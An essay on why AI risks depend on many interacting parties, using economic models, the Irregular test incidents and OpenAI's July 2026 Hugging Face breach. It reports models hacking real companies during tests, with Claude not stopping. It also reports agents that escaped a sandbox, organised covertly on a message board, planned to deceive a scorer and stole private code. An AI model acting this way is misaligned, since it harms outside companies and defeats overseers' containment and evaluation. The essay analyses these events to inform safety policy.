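An essay on AI risk management for the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that protecting each component separately may not prevent much harm. Its example is Hurricane Katrina, which killed nearly 1,400 people. After New Orleans' levees failed, the authorities built a $14.5 billion flood-control system. But weakened public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to the deaths, and better levees don't fix those problems. Similarly, a hospital whose own network survives an attack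 may still have to turn patients away if its laboratory and ambulance service are offline.

### Preparing for incidents together

Organisations that depend on one another can agree in advance what each will do in an emergency. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that AI policy neglects this kind of planning. Developers' safety policies set out what the company itself will do when a model becomes more dangerous, such as withholding it until better safeguards exist. They give much less guidance on how developers, cloud companies, hospitals and governments should respond together once prevention has failed.

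According to Mengesha, preparation is neglected partly because it is a public good, so a company that pays for staff and spare capacity gets only some of the benefit. A company may also be reluctant to write down in advance when it would restrict a product, because that would limit its freedom to decide later while competitors keep theirs.

Hugging Face's trouble with guardrails in July fits this argument. The company might have been able to keep using the models if their developers had agreed beforehand on how to verify a victim and lift the restrictions. Anthropic already had a programme that removed some restrictions for vetted security professionals, but such a programme helps in an emergency only if the victim has joined or can join within hours.

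Mengesha proposes a public registry of emergency plans. An independent panel would write scenarios, such as a cyberattack that disables safety systems in biological laboratories. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and public agencies would each file a plan stating what would trigger a response, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The registry's staff could spot incompatible plans, or a task that everyone had left to someone else. To discourage empty promises, companies could post bonds they would lose if they failed to act.

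Other fields have parts of such a system. The International Health Regulations require states to report certain outbreaks within fixed times, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has standard categories for nuclear incidents, so that countries don't have to argue over terms during an emergency. AI incidents are harder to classify, as Mengesha acknowledges, because one event can spread from computers to laboratories or power supplies. The proposal relies on these comparisons and hasn't been tried for AI. Bengio and colleagues give some support to its diagnosis, describing current efforts to make societies more resilient to AI as "uneven and largely untested".

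Joint preparation also needs information about past incidents. The EU's AI Act requires developers to report some of them, but the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that this duty has important gaps and that regulators should interpret it broadly. It cites the attack on Hugging Face, a May 2026 incident involving the software package distributor RubyGems, and a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The Act gives EU regulators a way to share what they learn with their American counterparts, but they can share only the incidents they hear about.

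## Risks that depend on the least careful developer

In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, in Scotland. Terrorists had checked in the bag containing it at Malta, on an airline with minimal security. The bag changed planes in Frankfurt and London, and neither airport inspected it, because each assumed that staff in Malta had done so. Pan Am would not have prevented the bombing by screening every bag it checked in itself.

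Kunreuther and Heal (2002) cite this case in *Interdependent Security* and argue that one airline's carelessness can make it rational for the others to be careless too.

### Two parties that can harm each other

Suppose two identical companies each decide whether to pay *c* for protection against a loss *L*. An unprotected company causes its own loss with probability *p* and inflicts the same loss on the other company with probability *q*. Protection stops a company from harming itself or the other, but it can't stop harm that arrives from outside. Each company's expected cost is then:

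| | The other protects | The other doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Company protects | *c* | *c* + *qL* |
| Company doesn't | *pL* | *pL* + (1 − *p*)*qL* |

The factor (1 − *p*) is there because a company can suffer this loss only once, so harm from outside adds no further loss if the company has already ruined itself.

If the other company protects, protection is worthwhile when *c* < *pL*. If the other doesn't, protection is worthwhile when *c* + *qL* < *pL* + (1 − *p*)*qL*, which simplifies to

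*c* < *p*(1 − *q*)*L*

The second limit is lower because protection benefits a company less when another company is careless. The protected company still faces the chance *q* of losing everything.

For AI developers, the harm from outside could be a public backlash. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that one developer's carelessness could devastate the industry, and compares the danger to Three Mile Island, the 1979 nuclear accident in Pennsylvania. Take two developers with *p* = 0.2, *q* = 0.5, *L* = 100 and *c* = 12. If both protect, each pays 12, and if neither does, each expects to lose 20 + 0.8 × 50 = 60. But a developer that starts protecting alone pays 12 and still expects to lose 50 through the other, for a total of 62, so it is better off staying careless. Once both protect, neither gains by stopping alone, because it would expect to lose 20 to save 12.

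With the same *p*, *q* and *L*, the outcome depends on the cost of protection:

| Cost of protection | What each developer does | Cheapest outcome for the two together |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10 | Protects, whatever the other does | Both protect |
| 10 to 20 | Protects if the other does | Both protect |
| 20 to 60 | Doesn't protect | Both protect |
| Above 60 | Doesn't protect | Neither protects |

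When protection costs less than 10, individual decisions are enough. Between 10 and 20, each developer only needs good reason to believe that the other will protect itself, and neither would want to break an agreement to do so. Between 20 and 60, the developers face a prisoner's dilemma. Each saves money by breaking the agreement, so someone has to enforce it or pay for the protection.

Competition can push developers into that harder range. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, notes that slowing down for safety puts a developer at a direct competitive disadvantage. Suppose a developer that skips protection wins some of its careful rival's customers. In the example with *c* = 12, if those customers are worth more than 8, a developer does better by skipping protection even when its rival is careful.

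How much a careless rival weakens the motive to protect depends on two features of the loss. One is whether it can happen only once. A more general model, also titled *Interdependent Security* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2004), allows losses to add up. Two careless developers then expect to lose 70 each rather than 60. Because a developer that protects itself alone expects to lose only 62, both protect. The once-only assumption fits a disaster that closes a company down well, but it fits data breaches poorly because they can happen repeatedly.

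The other feature is the size of *q*. The range of costs in which developers wait for each other is *pqL* wide, so if *q* were 0.02 instead of 0.5, it would run only from 19.6 to 20. A single rival that is unlikely to cause a disaster therefore does little to discourage protection, though several rivals discourage it more. Kunreuther and Heal distinguish airlines, where a dangerous bag goes to only one other carrier, from computer networks, where one infected machine can compromise all the others. In a network, the incentive to protect a machine approaches zero as the number of unprotected machines grows. If the developer in the example had four careless rivals, each with a 0.5 chance of ruining it, it would pay for protection only if the cost were below 1.25.

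Even when rivals barely discourage each other from taking care, each still ignores how its own care benefits the other. *Self-Protection and Insurance with Interdependencies* (Muermann and Kunreuther, 2007) gives formulas for how much this matters when parties can choose how much protection to buy. Suppose, for example, that two parties each start with a 20% chance of a loss of 100, that a loss at one always spreads to the other, and that cutting the chance by *d* costs 600*d*². A party that could not harm or be harmed by the other would cut its chance to 11.7%. When the two decide separately, each cuts its chance only to 12.7%, one percentage point higher because the risk from the other discourages protection. If they decided together, each would cut its chance to 4%.

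### How a few parties can bring in the rest

When each party would protect itself if enough others did, a few parties can change everyone's behaviour. Heal and Kunreuther call this tipping and illustrate it with three airlines that would each lose 1,000 to a bomb. Airlines 1 and 2 can buy screening for 85 each. Airline 3, which is more dangerous to the others, would have to pay 200.

When no airline screens bags, airlines 1 and 2 would each pay at most 63 for screening, so they don't buy it. If a regulator or an industry association makes airline 3 screen its bags, the most each would pay rises to 90, and both buy screening without further pressure. The expected cost falls from 433 to 85 for each of them, and from 352 to 200 for airline 3.

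Airline 3 wouldn't have started this on its own, because screening alone was worth only 162 to it, 38 less than it cost. Airlines 1 and 2 stood to save 348 each, so they could have paid airline 3 the difference themselves, without a regulator.

Heal and Kunreuther prove that, under their assumptions, the smallest group that can tip the rest is also the cheapest to persuade. It consists of the parties whose failures most endanger the others. In AI, this group need not include the market leader or the company with the best reputation for safety. If an already careful developer becomes more careful, it won't tip its rivals, because it posed little danger to them before.

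Displacement can make tipping easier. If attackers avoid protected airlines, each airline that adds screening makes the remaining ones more likely targets, which gives them another reason to add it too. The same displacement that made the warehouse owners buy too many alarms can lead airlines to add the screening they need as a group.

With some kinds of protection, however, one party's adoption can't prompt others to follow. A fully effective vaccine protects its user whatever other people do, so as more people get vaccinated, the rest have less to fear and less reason to get vaccinated themselves. Similarly, a company that can use a rival's discovery has less reason to fund its own research. Reeling (2015), in *Managing Biological and Linked Pollutants*, finds that the outcome also depends on how much control a party has over its own risk. He studied farmers whose livestock can catch disease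 from outside the region or from neighbouring farms, with the 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic in Britain as his numerical example. Farmers can get stuck at a low level of precaution when most of their risk depends on their neighbours, but not when their own precautions control enough of it. Compensation that rises with a farmer's precautions can also keep farmers from getting stuck.

### Total effort, weakest link and best shot

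Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, noticed that the level of a public good isn't always the sum of individual contributions. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies this idea to computer security, using a walled city as an example. The city's safety depends on total effort if the wall's strength comes from all the builders' combined work, on the weakest link if attackers can climb over the lowest stretch, and on the best shot if there are several walls and only the highest matters.

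| Case | Protection from efforts *x*₁ and *x*₂ | Closest AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort | *x*₁ + *x*₂ | Searching shared open-source software for flaws |
| Weakest link | The smaller of the two | Preventing a catastrophe that any one developer could cause |
| Best shot | The larger of the two | Discovering a safety method and publishing it |

When each party decides separately, the one with the most to gain per euro does all the work in Varian's total-effort and best-shot cases, and the others free ride. In the weakest-link case, the party with the least to gain per euro sets the level of effort for everyone. Adding parties therefore helps in the total-effort case, because it makes a very keen party more likely, but hurts in the weakest-link case, because it also makes a very reluctant one more likely.

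Hirshleifer found that voluntary action falls short by less in the weakest-link case than when efforts add up, and by the most in the best-shot case. Nobody can free ride in the weakest-link case, because anyone who slacks weakens the whole chain, including for themselves. Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested all three cases and found the same ordering. But participants in their experiments moved in sequence. This matters because, in Varian's model, a party that moves first in a weakest-link game can count on the other to match it, so the two don't get stuck at a low level of effort. AI developers, by contrast, often can't see how careful their rivals are.

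The result is also less reassuring when the developers have different costs. Suppose a unit of care costs four developers 1 each and a fifth developer 3. The group should keep adding care until another unit is worth only 1.4 to each developer, the average cost. But the fifth developer stops when another unit is worth 3 to it, and the other four then gain nothing by going further. They would do better to pay part of the fifth developer's costs than to improve their own safeguards.

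### Where the sorting is disputed

Finding a safety method is a best-shot problem, because one success, once published, is available to every developer. Getting developers to use the method is a weakest-link problem if preventing a catastrophe requires all of them to adopt it. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes the "safety tax", the extra cost or lost performance that a developer accepts in order to use a safe method. For example, building nothing more capable than the systems of 2010 would be safe, but developers would give up so much that many wouldn't comply.

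*Best practices already exist*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that adoption of safety measures is already the bottleneck. It cites the AI researcher Buck Shlegeris, who has a list of 40 fairly easy measures that companies are unwilling to take. The post acknowledges that nobody knows how to align a superintelligent system, so discovering new measures still matters for later models. It argues that using the known measures would provide the evidence on whether they are enough.

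Publication also does not benefit everyone equally. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that some safety advances also make systems more capable, so sharing them can spread dangerous abilities. They are more hopeful about funding, because a great power may gain enough from safety to pay for the research whatever others do, and the rest of the world then benefits too. But they add that great powers acting separately may intensify the race between them.

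The weakest-link label is also disputable. AI Safety Fundamentals, a course provider, argues that harmful decisions by a minority of influential decision makers, perhaps a single well-meaning one, may be enough to cause a catastrophe. That would make the least careful developer decisive. However, a careless company isn't yet the weakest link if its models are too weak to cause the catastrophe. If it is several months behind, the leaders' discoveries and the defenders' preparations may reduce the damage by the time it catches up. Economists call such intermediate cases "weaker link" goods, where the smallest contribution matters most but the others still count. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) finds that, for these goods, institutions can make everyone better off without outside enforcement.

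### Five developers and one disaster

Suppose five developers each have a 2% chance every year of causing a disaster that would harm everyone, and that these chances are independent. The chance that at least one of them does so in a given year is

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%

If one of the five developers cuts its own risk from 2% to 0.2%, the total risk falls only to 7.9%, whereas it falls to 4.9% if all five halve theirs.

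| | Chance in one year | Chance in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| All five at 2% | 9.6% | 64% |
| One at 0.2%, four at 2% | 7.9% | 56% |
| All five at 1% | 4.9% | 39% |

Even a developer that eliminated its own risk would still face a 7.8% yearly chance of disaster from the others. New entrants can also offset a developer's risk reduction. If one developer cuts its risk to 0.2% and a sixth developer with a 2% risk then joins, the total is 9.8%, slightly more than at the start.

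Every developer's improvement helps a little, so this isn't a pure weakest-link risk, but it comes closer to one as the differences between developers grow. Suppose four developers each have a risk of 0.2% and a fifth has 5%, for a total of 5.8%. Eliminating the risk from all four careful developers would lower the total to 5%, while halving the fifth's risk would lower it to 3.3%.

A developer can also take too much risk without being careless about its own survival. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two developers racing to deploy a system that could ruin both. Let *V* be what a successful launch is worth to the leader, *I* what it costs, *π* the chance that it goes safely and *D* the loss to each developer if it doesn't. The leader launches if

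*V* > (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*

For the two together, the launch is worthwhile only if

*V* > (*I* + 2(1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*

If *I* = 10, *D* = 100 and *π* = 0.9, the leader launches whenever success is worth more than 22.2, although it should launch only if success is worth at least 33.3. Between those values, a leader that fully accounts for its own expected loss still launches too early. The comparison covers only the two developers, so it leaves out benefits to customers, which would be a reason to launch sooner, and harm to the public, which would be a reason to wait.

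### How much developers' safety practices differ

Nobody can measure the 2% in the example for a real company, but outside organisations do grade companies' precautions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reproduces grades from the summer 2025 AI Safety Index, published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. One category covers how well companies have prepared for extreme risks from future AI systems. It includes their stated strategies and their research on keeping such systems under control.

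| Company | Grade | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | D | 1.0 |
| Google DeepMind | D− | 0.77 |
| Meta | F | 0.33 |
| xAI | F | 0.23 |
| Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) | F | 0 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0 |

These grades are over a year old, and a newer edition of the index has since come out. They also measure preparation rather than the chance of an accident, so a score of 1.0 doesn't mean three times less danger than a score of 0.33. Still, they suggest two problems. The companies at the bottom had done far less than those at the top, a gap that matters if the weakest-link argument is right. But no company scored above a D, so raising everyone to the leader's level would not have been enough by the index's own standard. Z.ai and DeepSeek scored zero, and they are also the two of the six companies whose open-weight models have come up repeatedly as alternatives to guarded ones.

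### Four developers and one testing contractor

The five-developer calculation assumes that accidents are independent. In 2026, models from Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, and the incidents had a common source. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that Irregular, an Israeli company assessing models for all three developers and for OpenAI, had misconfigured the test environment.

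Google's incidents happened in May. According to TelecomTalk's *Google Gemini Hacked Three Companies During a Cybersecurity Test*, Irregular had set up a "capture the flag" exercise, in which a model has to extract information from the software of made-up companies. One of them happened to have the same name as a real company. Irregular had unintentionally given Gemini, Google's model, internet access, and Gemini guessed passwords until it got into the real company's system. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* adds that in the other two cases, Gemini searched the web for the company's name, found other companies' login details in public repositories, and used them.

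Accounts differ on how Gemini reached the internet. TelecomTalk describes the access as an accident of the set-up, while Engadget reports that the model found and exploited a loophole. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said Gemini believed the sites were within the test's scope. Google also said the model stopped in all three cases once it realised the systems were real. Kerns (2026) reports in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that the model apparently took no information.

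Anthropic disclosed similar breaches by its model Claude during the summer, before Google confirmed those by Gemini. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) notes that Claude, unlike Gemini, didn't stop when it detected it was accessing real companies. Anthropic later reported a fourth incident.

Meta has also disclosed an incident linked to a test by Irregular. ETV Bharat reports Meta's position that its model neither escaped a secure test environment nor carried out an advanced attack. OpenAI disclosed a similar case. (The July break-in at Hugging Face, where many OpenAI agents acted together, raises further problems.)

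Google confirmed that Irregular ran its test, and an Irregular spokesperson said the problem was the same one that affected the other AI companies. Irregular says it told all the affected developers in late July and has since fixed every known issue on its side.

If every developer's 2% risk came from the same contractor's mistake, which would affect all five developers or none, the chance of a disaster in a given year would be 2% instead of the 9.6% calculated earlier. If one developer stopped using the contractor, the total would still be 2%, because the other four would remain exposed. The contractor could remove the risk for everyone by fixing its mistake, so it would be easier to persuade the contractor to act than to persuade all five developers.

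Each developer could still have acted separately, by checking that the test environment had no route to the internet or by training its model to stop when it reached a real system. If the published accounts are right, Gemini had the second safeguard and Claude lacked it. The companies harmed as a result had no part in the test and no say in how Anthropic trained its model or how Irregular set up its computers.

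The incidents also affected developers whose models had not misbehaved. Hindustan Times reports that the incidents helped prompt Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to call for an industry-wide slowdown, which would hold back careful and careless developers alike. Such pressure is one way *q* can be above zero.

Warning others about a shared fault is close to a best-shot problem, since one good report can alert everyone. If someone had noticed the first breach immediately and told Irregular's other customers, they could have checked their own test environments before running more tests. Google told the three companies that its model had entered, but decided not to announce the incidents publicly because the companies had suffered no harm. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) notes that the incidents stayed out of the news for months, until the *Wall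 Street Journal* reported them in September. In July, Irregular privately notified the developers it had tested. Developers that used other testing firms could have made the same mistake in the meantime, and a public report from Google would have reached them too.

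## AI systems that are safe alone and cause harm together

Even if every developer were careful, their combined actions could still cause harm. The best-studied example of this problem is in banking. Regulators limit how much a bank may hold in risky assets for each euro of its capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses. The limit protects the bank, because a bank with little capital can fail after a small loss. But when asset prices fall, many banks may have to sell at once to stay within their limits, and their sales push prices down further.

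In *Endogenous Risk*, Danielsson and Shin (2002) use the title term for shocks that a system itself generates and amplifies. They compare financial markets to poker, where the outcome depends on what the other players do. They argue that standard risk management treats markets like roulette, where nobody's bet affects the wheel.

### One round of forced selling

Suppose ten banks each hold shares worth €100 million, paid for with €10 million of capital and €90 million of borrowed money. No bank may hold shares worth more than ten times its capital, and every €100 million of sales lowers the share price by 1%. Bad news then lowers the price by 1%.

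The shares each bank holds are now worth €99 million. It still owes €90 million, so its capital has fallen to €9 million and its limit to €90 million, and it has to sell €9 million of shares. The ten banks together sell €90 million, which lowers the price by another 0.9%. Each bank loses a further €0.8 million of capital and has to sell again. When the selling stops, the price has fallen by about 4% and each bank has lost over a third of its capital. If only one of the ten banks had such a limit, the price would have fallen by about 1.1%.

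An inspector who visited any of these banks would have found it obeying the rules. One bank could not have stopped the spiral by refusing to sell, because the second fall would still have been 0.81%. A regulator could have stopped it by raising every bank's limit to 11 times capital, which would have let each bank keep its 99 of shares.

After the terrorist attacks of September 2001, British authorities suspended for several weeks a test that required life insurers to show they could survive a further 25% fall in the market. Danielsson and Shin complained that supervision otherwise still looked at each institution separately. Since the 2008 financial crisis, many countries have also made an authority, often the central bank, responsible for watching the financial system as a whole.

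Rules that force selling also contributed to the crash of 19 October 1987. Some investors followed a strategy called portfolio insurance, which limits losses by selling shares as prices fall. Formal programmes of this kind covered around $100 billion, only about 3% of the market's value. In the three trading days before the crash, the market fell by around 10%. Under the programmes, investors should have sold about $12 billion of shares by then, but they had sold only $4 billion, leaving much of the selling still to come when the market opened on Monday.

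Danielsson and Shin's other example is London's Millennium Bridge, which began to sway violently on its opening day in 2000. People all adjusted their steps at the same time to keep their balance, which made the bridge sway more. Engineers later found that the movement increased only slightly as the number of people on the bridge rose to 156, then sharply when ten more joined them. Testing the bridge with 100 people would not have revealed the problem, and testing a handful of AI agents could likewise miss problems that appear only with more of them.

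### Many users of one model

In a hypothetical region, ten hospitals each rely on an AI tool that fails on 1% of days. The region can cope with failures at up to five hospitals at once. If the hospitals use ten different tools that fail independently, six will practically never fail on the same day. If they all use the same tool and every fault affects all its users, the region has a crisis three or four times a year. In both cases, a test at one hospital would find that its tool works on 99% of days.

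Researchers call the reliance of many decision-makers on one system algorithmic monoculture. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed that firms that share a hiring algorithm can be worse off as a group, even if the algorithm is more accurate than each firm's own judgement. When two firms use the same ranking of applicants, the firm that chooses second has no independent assessment of the remaining applicants.

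An experiment with language models measured how much variety copies of one model provide. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) had ten agents running the same model bet on the answers to questions, and compared which of 50 questions each got wrong. If the errors of *N* agents have an average correlation of *ρ*, the agents are worth about as much as this number of independent forecasters:

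*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1) × *ρ*)

Agents running the same model had an average correlation of 0.68 across four model families, so ten of them were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market of ten agents got 67.6% of answers right, compared with 70.2% for one agent. The difference is within the margin of error of about five points, so the group wasn't necessarily worse, but there is no sign that the other nine agents helped.

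Buying from another company may not add much variety either. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini on 568 forecasting questions that had since been resolved. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. By the same formula, the three models together were equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters.

Some of this agreement may be harmless or unavoidable. The models had probably seen some of the answers in training, and any group of forecasters will be wrong together about an event that surprises everyone. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that the amount of monoculture a study finds depends on which models and questions researchers include and how much agreement they would expect from independent models.

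Monoculture also matters less in some settings than in others. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) analysed a hiring market in which employers rely on advice and concluded that monoculture doesn't seem to be a serious risk to overall welfare there. When one applicant loses a job to another, the second gains much of what the first loses. In the hospital example, nobody gains, and the sixth failure does far more damage than the first.

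A hospital can protect itself by keeping a procedure that works without AI. A developer can release updates to a few customers at a time, so a faulty update doesn't reach everyone at once. More testing can make faults rarer, but each remaining fault still affects all ten hospitals. Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't help here, because nobody is misusing it.

### Pricing agents that never agree on a price

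AI agents can also cause harm together when all of them work as intended. Suppose two shops each tell an agent to set prices that earn the most profit in the long run. The agents can't message each other, but each can see the other's prices. Both may keep prices high if each expects a price cut to start a price war.

For example, say each shop earns 12 a month if both charge a high price and 10 if both charge the competitive price. A shop that undercuts its rival earns 15 for one month, after which both charge the competitive price for good. Let *δ* be the weight a seller gives to next month's profit relative to this month's. The seller keeps its price high if

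*δ* ≥ (15 − 12) / (15 − 10) = 0.6

Therefore, only impatient sellers undercut their competitors. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) used a model of this kind to predict when high prices would last. They then ran experiments with agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, and made the agents patient or impatient by changing the time horizon in their instructions.

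| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two impatient agents | About 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one impatient agent | 10% |
| One agent with more market data than the other | 7% |
| A patient agent and a simpler algorithm that keeps learning by trial and error | 8% |
| Two patient agents, one running a smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
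| Five patient agents | 3% |

Keppo and colleagues found that customers paid 22% more with two patient agents than under competition, although each agent was following an ordinary business instruction. Testing one agent alone would not have revealed this, because an agent given a market to itself correctly set a price within 5% of the most profitable one.

Differences between sellers usually lowered prices, but a difference in model size didn't. The larger model set the price and the smaller one followed. Prices were also higher with three sellers than with two, so adding one competitor doesn't always lower them.

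Some evidence comes from outside the laboratory. Keppo and colleagues cite research by Assad and others on German petrol stations, which found that pricing algorithms raised profit margins only where all local competitors had adopted them. A regulator who examined one station's algorithm while its rivals still set prices by hand would have seen no increase.

The obvious individual safeguard is to warn each agent in its instructions. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) tested this with another DeepSeek model, using Fish and colleagues' earlier set-up. Two agents set prices for 300 rounds, with 21 runs for each of two sets of instructions. Prices ended above the competitive level in 76% of runs when the instructions stressed avoiding anything that might undermine profits, and in 29% when they mentioned that undercutting a rival can increase sales.

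Adding a warning lowered prices, but not to the competitive level. Prices came close to that level when sellers had to pay expected damages that rose with the overcharge, and adding another active seller lowered them further. Garra calls this evidence preliminary, and it comes from one inexpensive model.

A seller could add the warning on its own, but it would lose profit if the warning worked. A court or regulator would have to impose damages. The customers would benefit from either measure, but they cannot control the sellers' instructions.

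### Agents that divide up the work

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) distinguishes three ways groups of AI agents can fail. They can get in one another's way despite compatible goals (miscoordination), fight over incompatible goals (conflict), or cooperate against others' interests (collusion). The pricing agents colluded using only prices. Agents that can also exchange files and assign tasks may be able to do things together that none could do alone.

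The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face is the best-documented example, although it was an accident and not a controlled experiment. OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a specified flaw in a program. It had switched off the safeguards against misuse to measure the models' full abilities. Each agent was supposed to work without access to the internet or to other agents, but the agents could install software from a shared internal store.

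In its technical report on the breach, OpenAI traces the behaviour to May, two months earlier. During training, an agent that couldn't reach a file it needed left a note in the store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and began leaving their own. By 26 May, some agents had used a flaw in the store to reach the internet, partly by using information from these notes. In late June, agents taking the ExploitGym test gained administrator control of the store.

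On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the test, where they saw agents using the store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later, the agents' activity crashed the store. OpenAI then took the store offline, blocked the weaknesses it had found, and resumed testing on 7 July. The managers who handled incidents did not yet understand the significance of the messages.

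On 8 July, agents launched by OpenAI found a new way to leave messages. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents used this message board, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research.

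Most of these agents had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the answers without doing the tasks. They expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained each answer, so they looked for ways to deceive it. OpenAI had never set up that check, so the agents could have cheated successfully on the first day.

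The agents divided up this work. One sent out hundreds of assignments, and METR found that 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. Others recruited agents that were low on computing budget to run experiments that would probably ruin those agents' own tasks but give the group useful information.

On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face login details on the internet and posted them to the board. The next day, agents found a way into the company's systems. Hundreds dropped their other projects to join in, including more than 90% of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours. Altogether, about 700 agents took part. They reached parts of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private collections of code before the company cut them off on 13 July.

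OpenAI describes the agents' activity at Hugging Face as an attempt to steal solutions to the test, while METR found that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. METR also judged that the group reached some milestones that even a single long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached. It cautions that this is hard to establish without more experiments, and that some of the coordination may have distracted the agents more than it helped.

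METR's investigation had other limits. Three people worked at OpenAI for six days and relied heavily on AI to analyse over a thousand very long records. The model they used, GPT-5.6 Sol, was one of the two that had taken part in the attack. OpenAI didn't pay METR, but it set the scope and could remove confidential information from the published account.

The breach is also an imperfect example of agents that are safe alone, because a single agent had already tried to break through the store's restrictions in May, before there was any message board. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool, and it believes this taught them to look for other ways to cooperate. Testing one agent could have revealed its readiness to break rules, but not what 700 such agents would do with one another's discoveries.

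### Whether better containment at OpenAI would have been enough

OpenAI could probably have prevented this breach by itself. It controlled the models, the test and the software store, and had weeks of warning. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI says that its current monitoring, which examines the agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, though this is easier to claim now that OpenAI knows what the monitoring should look for.

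Safeguards on each agent would also have helped. In tests after the incident, OpenAI found that running the models with the instructions and software of its public products could reduce their tendency to break into systems during ExploitGym more than 100-fold. But even a reduction that large may not be enough when a company runs many agents. If 5% of 20,000 agents would break the rules without these safeguards, a 100-fold reduction would still leave ten, and it took only one to start the message board. Removing the shared store, as OpenAI has since done in that research environment, makes it harder for those ten to recruit the rest.

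Researchers say better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). Other developers' models had also broken into real companies during tests, so OpenAI's containment would have covered only part of the risk. OpenAI expects criminals to deliberately build groups of attacking agents, and its containment can't stop agents running on someone else's computers.

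Better containment also depended entirely on OpenAI, but Hugging Face suffered much of the damage. The two companies didn't connect their investigations until a week after the attack ended. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day only as a customer worried about its own data.

On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face login details among its agents' files and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those logins and had found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. If developers had been required to report escapes like those in May and June to a shared body, Hugging Face might have known whom to ask as soon as it noticed the attack. This would have worked only if OpenAI had recognised the escapes as serious enough to report.

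### Who would pay for variety and circuit breakers

A defender of individual measures could reply that organisations can adopt the remedies without a regulator. A hospital can choose a different AI tool from the one its neighbours use, and a developer can install a circuit breaker, which automatically stops activity when something looks wrong. Stock exchanges use them to halt trading after a steep fall.

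OpenAI is already building something similar. After a serious alert, its teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody responds, and it plans to use several independent security controls so that a flaw in one isn't enough to get past them all.

These measures are useful, and OpenAI has its own reasons to pay for them, since the agents also broke into its systems. But stopping a test wastes computing time and delays research, and most alarms may be false. Suppose one alarm in 20 is real, and stopping costs the developer €100,000. A real breakout would cost the developer €600,000 and outsiders €3.4 million. Stopping would save the developer an expected €30,000, which is less than it costs, so the developer carries on. It would save the developer and outsiders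 together an expected €200,000. The developer would stop only if it expected to bear at least half of the total damage.

Variety in tools has a similar problem. Suppose the ten hospitals all use a tool that fails on 1% of days, and the best alternative fails on 1.5% of days. A hospital that switches has almost two more bad days a year. If four hospitals switch, the other six still fail together, which is one more than the region can handle. If a fifth switches and the two tools fail independently, crises happen once in 18 years instead of three or four times a year.

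Each hospital would prefer that five others switch. A company that owned all ten would switch five of them, because it would bear the extra bad days but also benefit from avoiding the crises. Separate hospitals would need an agreement, or a health ministry that pays five of them to use the less reliable tool. They would also have to check that the two tools fail at different times, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* gives some reason to doubt that they do.

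Even when variety exists, it can disappear as people copy whatever succeeds. In the 1990s, the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management made large profits by betting that the prices of similar assets would converge. Danielsson and Shin describe how other funds and the big investment banks copied it until many held similar positions, which created the conditions for the crisis of 1998. Users of AI have the same reason to pick whichever model did best last year. Sellers have even less reason to want variety, because variety lowered the prices they could charge in the pricing experiments.

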